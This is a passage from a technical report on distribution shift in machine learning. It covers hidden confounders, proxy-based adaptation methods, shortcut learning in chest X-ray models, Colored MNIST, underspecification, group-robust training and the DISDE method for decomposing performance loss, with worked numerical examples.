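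Testing on held-out data could not have revealed the danger, because the asthma patients in that data had received the same care. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients because, although it had also learned the asthma pattern, they could see that weight and change it, whereas nobody could tell what else the networks had learned.

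Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used the same data to train a newer model that draws a readable graph for each input. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, receive earlier and more aggressive care. Their remedy was to delete such a term or redraw its graph by hand. Somebody has to notice the problem first, and the correction relies on judgement, because data without a record of treatment cannot be used to estimate how dangerous asthma would be for patients who stayed at home.

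The case is strong evidence that an accurate model can learn a dangerous association from correct labels. The project stopped the networks before they reached patients, so the case does not show a failure in use. The explanation relies on the doctors' knowledge of how the hospitals treated asthma, because those 46 inputs could not confirm it.

### Selection into the dataset

The mix of hidden groups can also differ because of which patients end up in the records. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model developed on hospital admissions and then used in primary care. Patients in hospital are usually sicker, and many have already passed through a filter, such as a referral from a general practitioner (GP). The model may therefore misjudge the risk of patients who see a GP early in an illness.

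Let S = 1 mean that a patient enters the hospital's records. Among patients with the same recorded inputs, selection changes the weights in the mixture formula to

P(u | X, S = 1) = P(u | X) × P(S = 1 | X, u) / P(S = 1 | X).

Suppose 10% of the people who see a GP with a certain temperature and heart rate look seriously ill, but nobody records this impression. Of those who look ill, 40% develop sepsis, compared with 2% of the others, so the overall risk is 5.8%. The GP sends 80% of the ill-looking patients to hospital and 5% of the rest. Ill-looking patients then make up 64% of those admitted, and the risk among admitted patients is 26%. A model trained in the hospital would predict a 26% risk for anyone with this temperature and heart rate, more than four times the true risk among the GP's patients. If the GP had recorded the impression and the model had used it, the difference between the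 two groups would have been a covariate shift, and the model's estimates would have stayed correct.

### What a proxy can add

Even if nobody recorded U, the data may include a proxy for it, meaning a variable that depends on U. In the drug trial, let the proxy W be a crude test for the strain that comes back positive for 80% of strain B cases and 20% of strain A cases.

Adding W to the inputs and training as usual does not help here. Strain B is so rare in the training data that a patient with a positive test has only a 31% chance of having it. Treated patients with positive tests still recover 72% of the time, so the best rule remains "predict X", and its accuracy in the later wave remains 36%. In other settings, a proxy is useful as an ordinary input. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) finds that a proxy for an unrecorded cause improves predictions while its relationship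 to that cause is stable and worsens them when that relationship is disturbed strongly enough.

The proxy is more useful as a measure of how the mix has changed. The share of positive tests rises from 26% in training to 74% in the later wave, which puts strain B's share there at (0.74 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 90%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the formula that turns such a share into a corrected prediction:

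Q(Y | X) ∝ Σ_u P(Y | X, u) × P(u | X) × Q(u) / P(u).

For treated patients, this gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.36, which is correct. A model that used this figure would reverse its rule and be right 64% of the time.

The calculation works only if the test is equally reliable in both waves and is related to treatment and recovery only through the strain. The test must also distinguish the strains. If 20% of patients with each strain tested positive, the calculation of strain B's share would divide by zero. When U has more values, the table of P(W | U) must have full rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The calculation also used the test's error rates and each strain's recovery rates, which nobody could measure directly without recording the strain. Proxy methods differ mainly in how they get around this.

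Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recover the hidden groups from the training data, using a proxy and a further variable that they call a concept. Within each group, the inputs influence the label only through the concept. For example, the concept might be a doctor's summary of a patient's record, with the patient's region as a proxy for income. Neither the proxy nor the concept is needed in deployment, where unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the new mix of groups, provided the inputs depend on U. (In the drug trial they don't, so one would need test results from the later wave.) In a simulation where the hidden group's share rose from 10% to 90%, as in the drug trial, the ordinary model's AUC fell from 0.956 to 0.686. The adapted model reached 0.813, and a version given the true groups reached 0.917. Reweighting for label shift gave an AUC of 0.685, and reweighting for covariate shift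 gave 0.327. The researchers designed this example to suit the method, and they note that the assumptions usually cannot be tested because U is unobserved.

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid recovering U at all. They look for a "bridge function" h(w, x) whose average over the proxy gives the right prediction in every environment. Suppose the drug trial had a second training environment in which the strains were equally common, so that 50% of tests were positive and 60% of treated patients recovered. For treated patients, the two environments give

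0.74 × h(negative) + 0.26 × h(positive) = 0.84

0.50 × h(negative) + 0.50 × h(positive) = 0.60.

The solution is h(negative) = 1.1 and h(positive) = 0.1. These values are not probabilities, but averaging them over the later wave's test results gives 0.26 × 1.1 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.36, which is again correct. The method requires the proxy in deployment and at least as many training environments as U has values, with sufficiently different mixes of those values. It does not require the test's error rates or any cases whose strain is known. If U is continuous, no finite number of environments guarantees the right answer, though more of them should reduce the error. A concept variable recorded in both settings can replace the extra environments.

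Tsai and colleagues tested the version with several environments on three simulated tasks. The largest gain in AUC was from 0.80 to 0.88, and the smallest was from 0.85 to 0.86. On chest X-rays, with the patient's age as the proxy and an artificially changed link between sex and diagnosis, that version did no better than comparable models without adaptation. The researchers suggest that two training environments may have been too few or too alike. The version with a concept recovered much of the lost performance, but its concept was a numerical summary of the radiologist's report. The labels came from the same reports, so having the reports for the deployment patients comes close to having their labels.

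*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs less data. It requires only one proxy with a limited number of values, and only during training. The method first learns to predict the proxy from the inputs through a small number of hidden groups, then trains a separate predictor for each group. In deployment, it estimates the new mix of groups from unlabelled inputs and reweights the predictors. However, it assumes that for every hidden group, some inputs make membership more likely than not. The drug trial breaks this assumption because a patient's treatment gives no information about the strain.

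In a simulation with three hidden groups, this method was 89.6% accurate after the shift, compared with 48.4% for ERM. Prashant and colleagues also ran it on five prediction tasks from US census data, two of which used several data sources instead of a proxy:

| Task | Hidden variable | Extra information | ERM | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | Recorded proxies | 67.0% | 70.9% |
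| Public health coverage | Age | Artificial proxy | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Long commute | State | Artificial proxy | 55.2% | 65.8% |
| Income | State | Several data sources | 80.5% | 88.3% |
| Moved home in the past year | State | Several data sources | 75.5% | 75.8% |

The gains range from negligible to about ten points. The records are of real people, but the researchers created the shifts by resampling. In the three proxy tasks, they reversed the mix from 95% and 5% to 5% and 95%. Only the employment task used recorded proxies, such as public insurance coverage. On that task, a method without a proxy came within a point of the adapted model. The results show that the correction can work when its assumptions roughly hold, but they don't show how often a hospital or a bank would have a suitable proxy.

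Proxies in practice are often cruder than these methods assume. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, give the example of an inspector who judges the quality of drones from several manufacturers but cannot tell some levels of quality apart. They prove that the right predictor can still be found if the training environments mix the distinguishable groups in sufficiently different ways. One of their conditions is that the quality levels the inspector confuses must affect flight in the same way. If they affect it differently, the correction could fail.

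No proxy can make up for a group that is missing from the training data. If strain B had never occurred there, a test might reveal its arrival, but the data would not show how patients with it respond to the drug. In the correction formula, Q(u)/P(u) would have zero in the denominator. Alabdulmohsin, Tsai and Prashant and their colleagues therefore all assume that every value of U found in deployment also occurs in training. The regression of Reddy and colleagues extrapolated beyond its training values, but only by extending a straight line, which cannot be done from one strain to another because strains are categories.

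## Why does training settle on cues that later stop working?

A hidden variable can make an association unstable. Models sometimes rely on that association anyway, even when steadier information is available, because it predicts better on the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces an artificial task, Colored MNIST, in which the reader can check this by hand.

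### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. In the coloured version, the label starts as 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and as 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flips with 25% probability. Each image is then coloured red or green. The colour matches the final label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

This report treats the label flips as real uncertainty in the outcome. For example, the digit could stand for a patient's condition on admission and the label for whether the patient recovers, which the condition predicts three times out of four. Every label is then correct. If the flips were read as labelling mistakes, the arithmetic would be the same, but the task would reveal little about models trained on correct labels.

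The table assumes equal numbers of images from the two training environments. A cue is "right" when it points to the final label.

| Per 400 images | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both right | 255 | 30 |
| Only colour right | 85 | 10 |
| Only shape right | 45 | 270 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 90 |
| Accuracy of "follow the colour" | 85% | 10% |
| Accuracy of "follow the shape" | 75% | 75% |

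When colour and shape disagree in training, colour is right 85 times out of 130. The most accurate rule therefore always follows colour, and using shape as well does not improve its accuracy. The same rule is also the most accurate within each training environment. Preferring colour is correct by ERM's objective, and, as with the cough rule, neither more data nor a held-out test would reveal the problem.

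The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM was 87.4% accurate in the training environments and 17.1% accurate in the test environment. No rule can beat 85% on new images from the training environments, so the network had probably memorised some of its examples. A network that saw only greyscale images was 73.5% accurate in training and 73.0% accurate in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation came fairly close, with 66.9% in the test environment. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) still uses the task as a benchmark.

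Colour is an effect of the label here, as coughing was an effect of the disease. A hidden confounder can also create an unstable cue. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues give an example in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, where a model predicts from a product review's text how many readers will mark it as helpful. If people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers also give more "helpful" votes, cheerful wording will predict votes even though it doesn't cause them. The association will change if the proportion of book reviews changes.

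### When the stable cue predicts perfectly

A model that ignores colour in Colored MNIST loses accuracy on the training data, but in many recognition tasks a model could ignore such cues without losing accuracy. A cow's shape is enough to tell it from a camel, yet a network trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts may call a cow on a beach a camel. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two mechanisms, geometric skew and statistical skew, by which this happens even when shape predicts the label perfectly and is easy to use.

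Both are visible in a linear classifier with two inputs:

score = w₁ × shape + w₂ × background.

A positive score means "cow". The background input is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and the shape input is positive for cows and negative for camels. Many pairs of weights classify the training pictures perfectly. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. On data like these, with common loss functions, it gradually moves towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training picture a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

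Suppose that a clearly visible cow has a shape value of 1 and a partly hidden one has 0.2, with the signs reversed for camels. If one picture in 200 shows a partly hidden animal, 950 pictures with the usual background will almost certainly include some, while 50 with the unusual background will probably include none. A classifier that uses shape alone needs a shape weight of w₁ = 5 to give a partly hidden cow a score of 1. If it also uses the background, with w₁ = 5/3 and a background weight of w₂ = 2/3, a partly hidden cow on grass scores 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, and a clearly visible cow on sand scores 5/3 − 2/3 = 1. The overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is then 1.8 instead of 5, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. A partly hidden cow on sand scores 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the classifier mislabels it as a camel.

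This is the geometric skew. It depends on the fact that a large group of pictures needs bigger weights than a small one, which Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority by shape alone, divided by the size needed for the whole training set. They prove that

1 − 2√r ≤ w₂ ≤ 1/r − 1.

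In the example, r is 1/5, so the bounds are wide, at about 0.1 and 4. They are more informative when r is near 0 or 1. As the minority shrinks and r approaches 0, w₂ must be close to 1 or higher, while w₂ must fall to zero as r approaches 1.

The statistical skew appears even if every animal is equally visible, with a shape value of 1 or −1. The max-margin classifier then ignores the background, but training takes extremely long to get there. Let p be the share of pictures with the usual background. If the loss is e^(−score) for cows and e^(score) for camels, and both weights start at zero, their values after training time t are

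w₁ = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w₂ = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

At first every picture has the same loss, so the majority affects the weights more than the minority does, and w₂ rises. Once the classifier gets all the pictures right, the loss becomes tiny and the weights change slowly. With p = 0.9, w₂ settles at about 1.1, while w₁ keeps growing, but only logarithmically. The ratio w₂/w₁ is 0.26 at t = 100, 0.13 at t = 10,000 and 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the relative influence of the background shrinks at this rate, in proportion to 1/ln t, for a whole class of such tasks.

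They also looked for the statistical skew in neural networks. They made two copies of each image, one with the usual cue and one with the opposite cue, so that the cue was useless for predicting the label. In a second dataset, they repeated the images with the usual cue until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Repetition adds no new images, so it can't make the majority harder to fit. Networks trained on the second dataset still relied more on the cue, both with handwritten digits and with photographs. The theorems apply only to linear classifiers, for which the two skews probably account for every failure in tasks this easy, whereas neural networks trained on real images can also fail for other reasons.

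### The preference for simple features

One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. They built images by placing a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half is enough, or nearly enough, to identify the class. A network trained on the photographs alone was 95.4% accurate.

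Four kinds of network trained on the joined images reached 100% accuracy, and all of them relied on the digit alone. Replacing the photographs with random ones did not change the networks' outputs, but replacing the digits with random ones reduced their accuracy to chance. If the digits later stopped matching the vehicles, these networks would still classify images by the digit.

Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for a small network with two informative inputs. The first input is −1 for one class and 1 for the other, so one threshold separates them. The second is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other, so separating them takes two thresholds. Early in training, the network's average response to each input is close to a straight line. A straight line can separate the classes using the first input, but the −1s and 1s of the second cancel out, so its weight hardly changes.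 After a few steps, the network classifies nearly every example correctly using the first input. The loss is then almost zero, so further training does little to make the network learn the second.

The preference for simple inputs can even reduce in-distribution accuracy. In another experiment, the simple input allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex inputs allowed 100%. Networks trained without the simple input reached 100%, but those trained with it stayed at about 95%. Training therefore failed to find the best rule even for the training distribution, unlike in Colored MNIST, where ERM finds that rule but it fails elsewhere. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading examples, solved the problem.

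All of these datasets were designed to have one feature much simpler than the rest. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say that researchers rely on such artificial data because there is no general definition of a feature. Unstable cues in real data may tend to be the simple ones, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a hypothesis. It is plausible for a green background, but less obviously so for a hospital's way of processing X-rays.

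### Equal scores, different models

Held-out data may also not be enough to tell which cue a model uses. In the first weeks of an epidemic, for example, case numbers show how fast infections grow but not why. Under a standard epidemic model, the daily growth rate is β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 could come from β = 0.3 and D = 10 or from β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second.

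*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of this example to explain underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently in other settings, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the procedure returns.

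To test this, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The researchers then ran stress tests, which check a model on inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
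|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

A standard deviation of 2.4 points across 50 copies implies a gap of roughly ten points between the best and the worst on pixelated images. Chance in the choice of test images would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do better on pixelated images.

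Underspecification explains the spread between copies, but not the 56-point fall they share. On ObjectNet, the most natural of these shifts, the seed made little difference. A new seed would not help in Colored MNIST either, because every well-trained model should follow the colour. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural, because the stable rule is less accurate on the training distribution. In an underspecified problem, a stable rule may score as well as the others, so choosing a better model need not reduce accuracy.

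The same pattern appeared in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the system differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007), although the new camera type supplied only 287 images. The probabilities from two of the copies were similarly reliable for all four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability for the fifth.

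### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Researchers often call a cue a shortcut if it works on held-out data but has little to do with the intended task. The best-documented medical examples come from chest X-rays. The pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the higher figure must therefore have come from ranking Mount Sinai patients, a third of whom had pneumonia, above NIH patients.

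The full results of the resampling experiment support this explanation. Each of the five datasets had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
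| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the gap between the two rates widened, the AUC rose at those hospitals and fell in Indiana. But the Indiana figures are based on only 39 pneumonia cases, so they are too uncertain to show by themselves that the model became worse there.

Zech and colleagues also examined which parts of an X-ray reveal the hospital it came from. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have removed the shortcut. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital would not remove the shortcut either. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among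 the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examines a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, several teams had trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design with 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The NIH images date from 1992 to 2015, before the disease existed, so the negative labels must be correct. But an image's source perfectly predicted its label, so a model could use any visible difference between the sources, such as an arrow drawn on a published figure, to help separate the classes.

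The models did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain. The positives and negatives in that dataset came from the same region, but still from separate collections. Models trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first dataset also did much worse.

The researchers considered other explanations. Simpler models had the same gap, so network size did not explain it. Positive labels might also have meant different things between the datasets, since some patients who test positive have normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

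DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts themselves. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a model, often picked out the left-right markers and the image edges. *Feature salience* gives a reason to discount this evidence. In its experiments, saliency maps highlighted a watermark almost as strongly when the model had never seen one in training as when the watermark had been a useful cue. DeGrave and colleagues also tested the markers directly, which is more convincing. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predictions shifted in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

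They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease, but the direct tests don't establish that share. Half of the performance did not carry over to the other dataset, and some of the rest may have come from shortcuts, because networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. A model that relies on such cues might pass an external test. Better data collection removes some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

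### Remedies that need group labels

If someone has recorded the unstable cue, training can take it into account. The usual approach divides the examples into groups by label and cue, such as cows on sand, and judges a model by its accuracy in the worst group. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) can train for the worst of these groups instead of the worst environment. It chooses

the f that minimises max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | g].

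In Colored MNIST, the rule "follow the colour" is right for every image whose colour matches its label and wrong for all the others, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. "Follow the shape" is right 75% of the time in every group, and no other rule has higher worst-group accuracy. Group DRO would therefore select the stable shape rule, even though ERM selects the colour rule on the same data.

Last-layer retraining takes less computation. It keeps the network's internal features and refits only the final step, which turns them into a prediction, on a smaller set of examples with balanced groups. This can work only if the network has already learned the stable feature. Shah and colleagues' tests with random photographs examined the networks' outputs, so they don't show whether the inner layers had kept any information about cars and trucks.

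Both remedies require someone to know which groups matter. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, point out that the relevant groups changed during the pandemic with new variants, vaccination and treatment. Leaving out a group can do harm. Suppose ERM's model has error rates of 10%, 20% and 10% in three equally large groups, and an alternative has 15%, 15% and 40%. If nobody has identified the third group, group DRO picks the alternative, because its highest error rate in the known groups is 15% rather than 20%. The error rate in the third group then rises from 10% to 40%. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that every population has at least one group whose omission either lets group DRO do worse than ERM on that group or leaves ERM's model among group DRO's best choices. This does not imply that every omission is harmful.

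Some methods train without group labels. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Automatic Feature Reweighting does something similar but retrains only the last layer. Both normally use group labels to choose their settings, though. When Gourabathina and colleagues withheld those labels, both methods had substantially lower worst-group accuracy than ERM on GRACE, an international registry of heart patients.

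Their own method corrects the last layer only along the directions where the original model's errors concentrate. Without group labels, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2% on intensive-care records and from 93.3% to 94.2% on GRACE. It had the best worst-group accuracy on five of the seven datasets they tried. The gains are useful, but the smaller one is close to the variation between training runs. All seven test sets also contain groups that occur in training.

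Reweighting cannot help when a group has no examples, as with a strain that never occurred in the drug trial's training data. The first COVID-19 dataset had no positive images from the NIH and no negative ones from the publications and websites, so group labels could not have made the model learn the disease rather than the source.

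## Can one tell which kind of shift has happened?

The right response to a distribution shift depends on its type. Reweighting the old data may be enough for a covariate shift, while a Y|X shift usually calls for new labels or new inputs. The people who run a model often have to choose a response with few labels or none, because inputs from deployment arrive immediately but outcomes may take months.

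### What unlabelled data cannot show

Suppose a hospital has labelled training data and any number of unlabelled inputs from deployment. Those inputs could come from either of two worlds. In one, P(Y | X) is the same as in training. In the other, every probability is the opposite, so that an input whose label used to be 1 in 80% of cases now has the label 1 in 20%. P(X) is identical in the two worlds, so the hospital has the same data in both, and any procedure it uses will return the same model f. But f is right in one world exactly as often as it is wrong in the other:

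accuracy of f in world 1 + accuracy of f in world 2 = 100%.

f is therefore no better than a coin toss in at least one of the worlds. Neither more inputs nor a better algorithm would help. The drug trial was a milder case, but a monitor that compared the inputs would have detected nothing wrong there either.

When the inputs change, the change alone may not show which type of shift has happened. In the original town 26% of people cough. Suppose the figure drops to 14% and nobody knows why. If this is covariate shift, a coughing person still has a 69% chance of being ill, and the cough rule is right 93% of the time. If it is label shift, this is the quiet year, when a coughing person has a 32% chance of being ill and the rule is right 90% of the time. The drop in coughing is consistent with either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally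 that unlabelled data can reveal a model's new accuracy only if one's assumptions about the shift leave a single possible Q(Y | X). If the shift is known to be a label shift, one can estimate the new label frequencies from the model's predictions, but no method works for both types when nobody knows which has occurred.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. If 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people cough, no mix of the two groups could produce a town where only 5% cough. Covariate shift is harder to rule out, because an unchanged P(Y | X) is compatible with any distribution of inputs, as long as every new input also occurs in training.

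Even knowing that P(Y | X) has stayed the same does not guarantee success. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies algorithms that receive labelled data from one environment and unlabelled data from another. In one of its examples, with numbers chosen here, the possible inputs are 1,000 evenly spaced points on a line. The training data contain only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and deployment contains only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. No point has two labels, so covariate shift holds. The two sets of inputs also look alike, because the share of the data in any stretch of the line differs between them by at most 0.2 percentage points. Yet a model that learns a single cut-off from the training data will be wrong almost every time in deployment.

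This exact case would not arise in practice, but the same difficulty is common. Two X-rays are never identical, so assuming that P(Y | X) is unchanged does not constrain the labels of new images unless one also assumes that similar images have similar labels.

Ben-David and colleagues consider two further assumptions: that the input distributions are close, and that some model of the type being used has low error in both environments. They prove that when the deployment data are unlabelled, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift with only one of these assumptions. The low-error assumption fails in the example, and checking it requires labels from deployment. They also construct pairs of tasks that look the same to the learner, where reweighting the training data greatly reduces the error in one and greatly increases it in the other. These are worst cases, and the researchers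 accept that adaptation often works.

### DISDE: splitting a rise in error

A modest number of deployment labels can help identify which kind of shift has happened. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed the method DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* for cases where there are enough labels to measure a model's error but perhaps too few to train a new model.

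Let r_P(x) be the model's average loss on training-distribution examples with input x, and r_Q(x) the same in deployment. A comparison of the two makes sense only at inputs that occur in both settings. DISDE therefore defines a shared input distribution S. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in training and deployment, then

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

An input that is rare in either setting is rare in S, and one that is missing from either is missing from S. The total change in loss then splits into three steps:

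R_Q(f) − R_P(f) =

(E_S[r_P(X)] − E_P[r_P(X)]), from training inputs to S

\+ E_S[r_Q(X) − r_P(X)], the change of P(Y | X) on S

\+ (E_Q[r_Q(X)] − E_S[r_Q(X)]), from S to deployment inputs.

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the sum is exact. A large first step means the deployment data contain more of the inputs that the model already handled poorly. A large last step means the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

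The move from the original town to the quarry town shows the calculation. In the original town, 26% of people cough, and the cough rule is wrong for 30.8% of them and 2.7% of the rest. In the quarry town, 58% cough, and the rule is wrong for 69.0% of them and 4.8% of the rest. The formula gives 0.26 × 0.58 / 0.84 = 0.180 for coughing and 0.74 × 0.42 / 1.16 = 0.268 for not coughing. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives S, a population in which 40% cough. The error is 10.0% in the original town, 14.0% on S with the old error rates, 30.5% on S with the new ones, and 42.0% in the quarry town. The table gives the differences between successive figures and the same calculation for the clinic and the quiet year.

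| Change in error (percentage points) | Clinic | Quiet year | Quarry town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs to S | +6.8 | −2.1 | +4.0 |
| Change of P(Y given X) on S | 0 | +5.2 | +16.6 |
| S to deployment inputs | +6.7 | −3.1 | +11.5 |
| Total (before rounding) | +13.5 | 0 | +32.0 |

The clinic's shift is purely covariate, so its middle step is zero. In the quiet year, the steps cancel and the total is zero, so a stable error rate does not prove that nothing has changed. In the drug trial, P(X) is the same in both waves, so S is too, and the middle step accounts for the whole 48-point loss of accuracy.

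In the quarry town, the dust changed one mechanism, yet DISDE assigns about 15 of the 32 points to the inputs. That is correct as a statistical description, because more people cough there and the rule is worse for people who cough, but it could mislead someone looking for the cause. Cai and colleagues note that another variable, such as the label, can replace X. With Y in that role, the method compares the two towns' error rates separately for ill and healthy people. Illness is equally common in both towns, so all 32 points then fall in the middle step, as a change in P(X | Y). Choosing between these two descriptions requires some knowledge of what causes what.

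Real inputs are too varied to count in this way, so DISDE uses a domain classifier, a second model that estimates from the input alone the probability that an example comes from deployment. If the data contain equal numbers of training and deployment examples, the classifier's ideal output is π(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Weighting each training example by π(x) and each deployment example by 1 − π(x) makes both samples resemble S.

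Cai and colleagues tested the method on a case with a hidden variable. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, leaving education out of the inputs, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. DISDE assigned 0.8 points of the drop to the first step, 6.3 to the change in P(Y | X) and 1.4 to the last step, with a standard error of about one point on the 6.3. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The researchers already knew that education was missing, but an analyst who had only the 6.3-point figure would have had to guess which variable to add.

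DISDE can also explain why a remedy fails. The researchers examined DANN, a method that trains a network to represent images so that training and deployment images are hard to tell apart. The task was to classify land use in satellite photographs, with training images from before 2013 and deployment images from 2016 onwards. Under ordinary training, the change in the distribution of representations accounted for 7.4 points of lost accuracy, and the change in the link between representation and label accounted for practically none. With DANN, the first change accounted for 1.7 points and the second for 5.3. DANN had made the representations more alike, as intended, but the same representation now went with different labels in training and deployment, and accuracy in deployment was no better.

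The method has several limits besides its need for deployment labels:

- The inputs must overlap. Cai and colleagues trained another employment model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on all ages. DISDE assigned 17.2 points to the last step and almost nothing to P(Y | X). This is a fair reason to collect data on older people, but it does not show that P(Y | X) was stable for them, since the training data had no older people to compare.
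- The domain classifier must estimate probabilities well. With images like those in the pneumonia study, where a network could almost always recognise the hospital, S would rest on the few that the classifier found ambiguous, and small mistakes in their weights would matter a great deal.
- It works for average losses, but not directly for measures such as accuracy in the worst group.
- A large middle step does not reveal its own cause. Missing education, a new definition of employment and a changed labour market could all produce the same 6.3 points.

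Researchers later used DISDE to sort the shifts in WhyShift, a benchmark of tabular data.

### Assigning the change to single mechanisms

A causal graph allows a finer split, because an analyst can replace the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and see what each one does. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) developed this approach to explain changes in data, and *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) extended it to changes in a model's performance.

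The effect of a replacement can depend on which mechanisms have already changed. Suppose a fourth town has the disease as rarely as in the quiet year and air as dusty as in the quarry town. The cough rule's error there is 48%, 38 points higher than in the original town. If the disease becomes rare first, the error does not change, and the dust then adds 38 points. If the dust comes first, it adds 32 points, and the rarer disease then adds 6 because there are more healthy people for the rule to misclassify.

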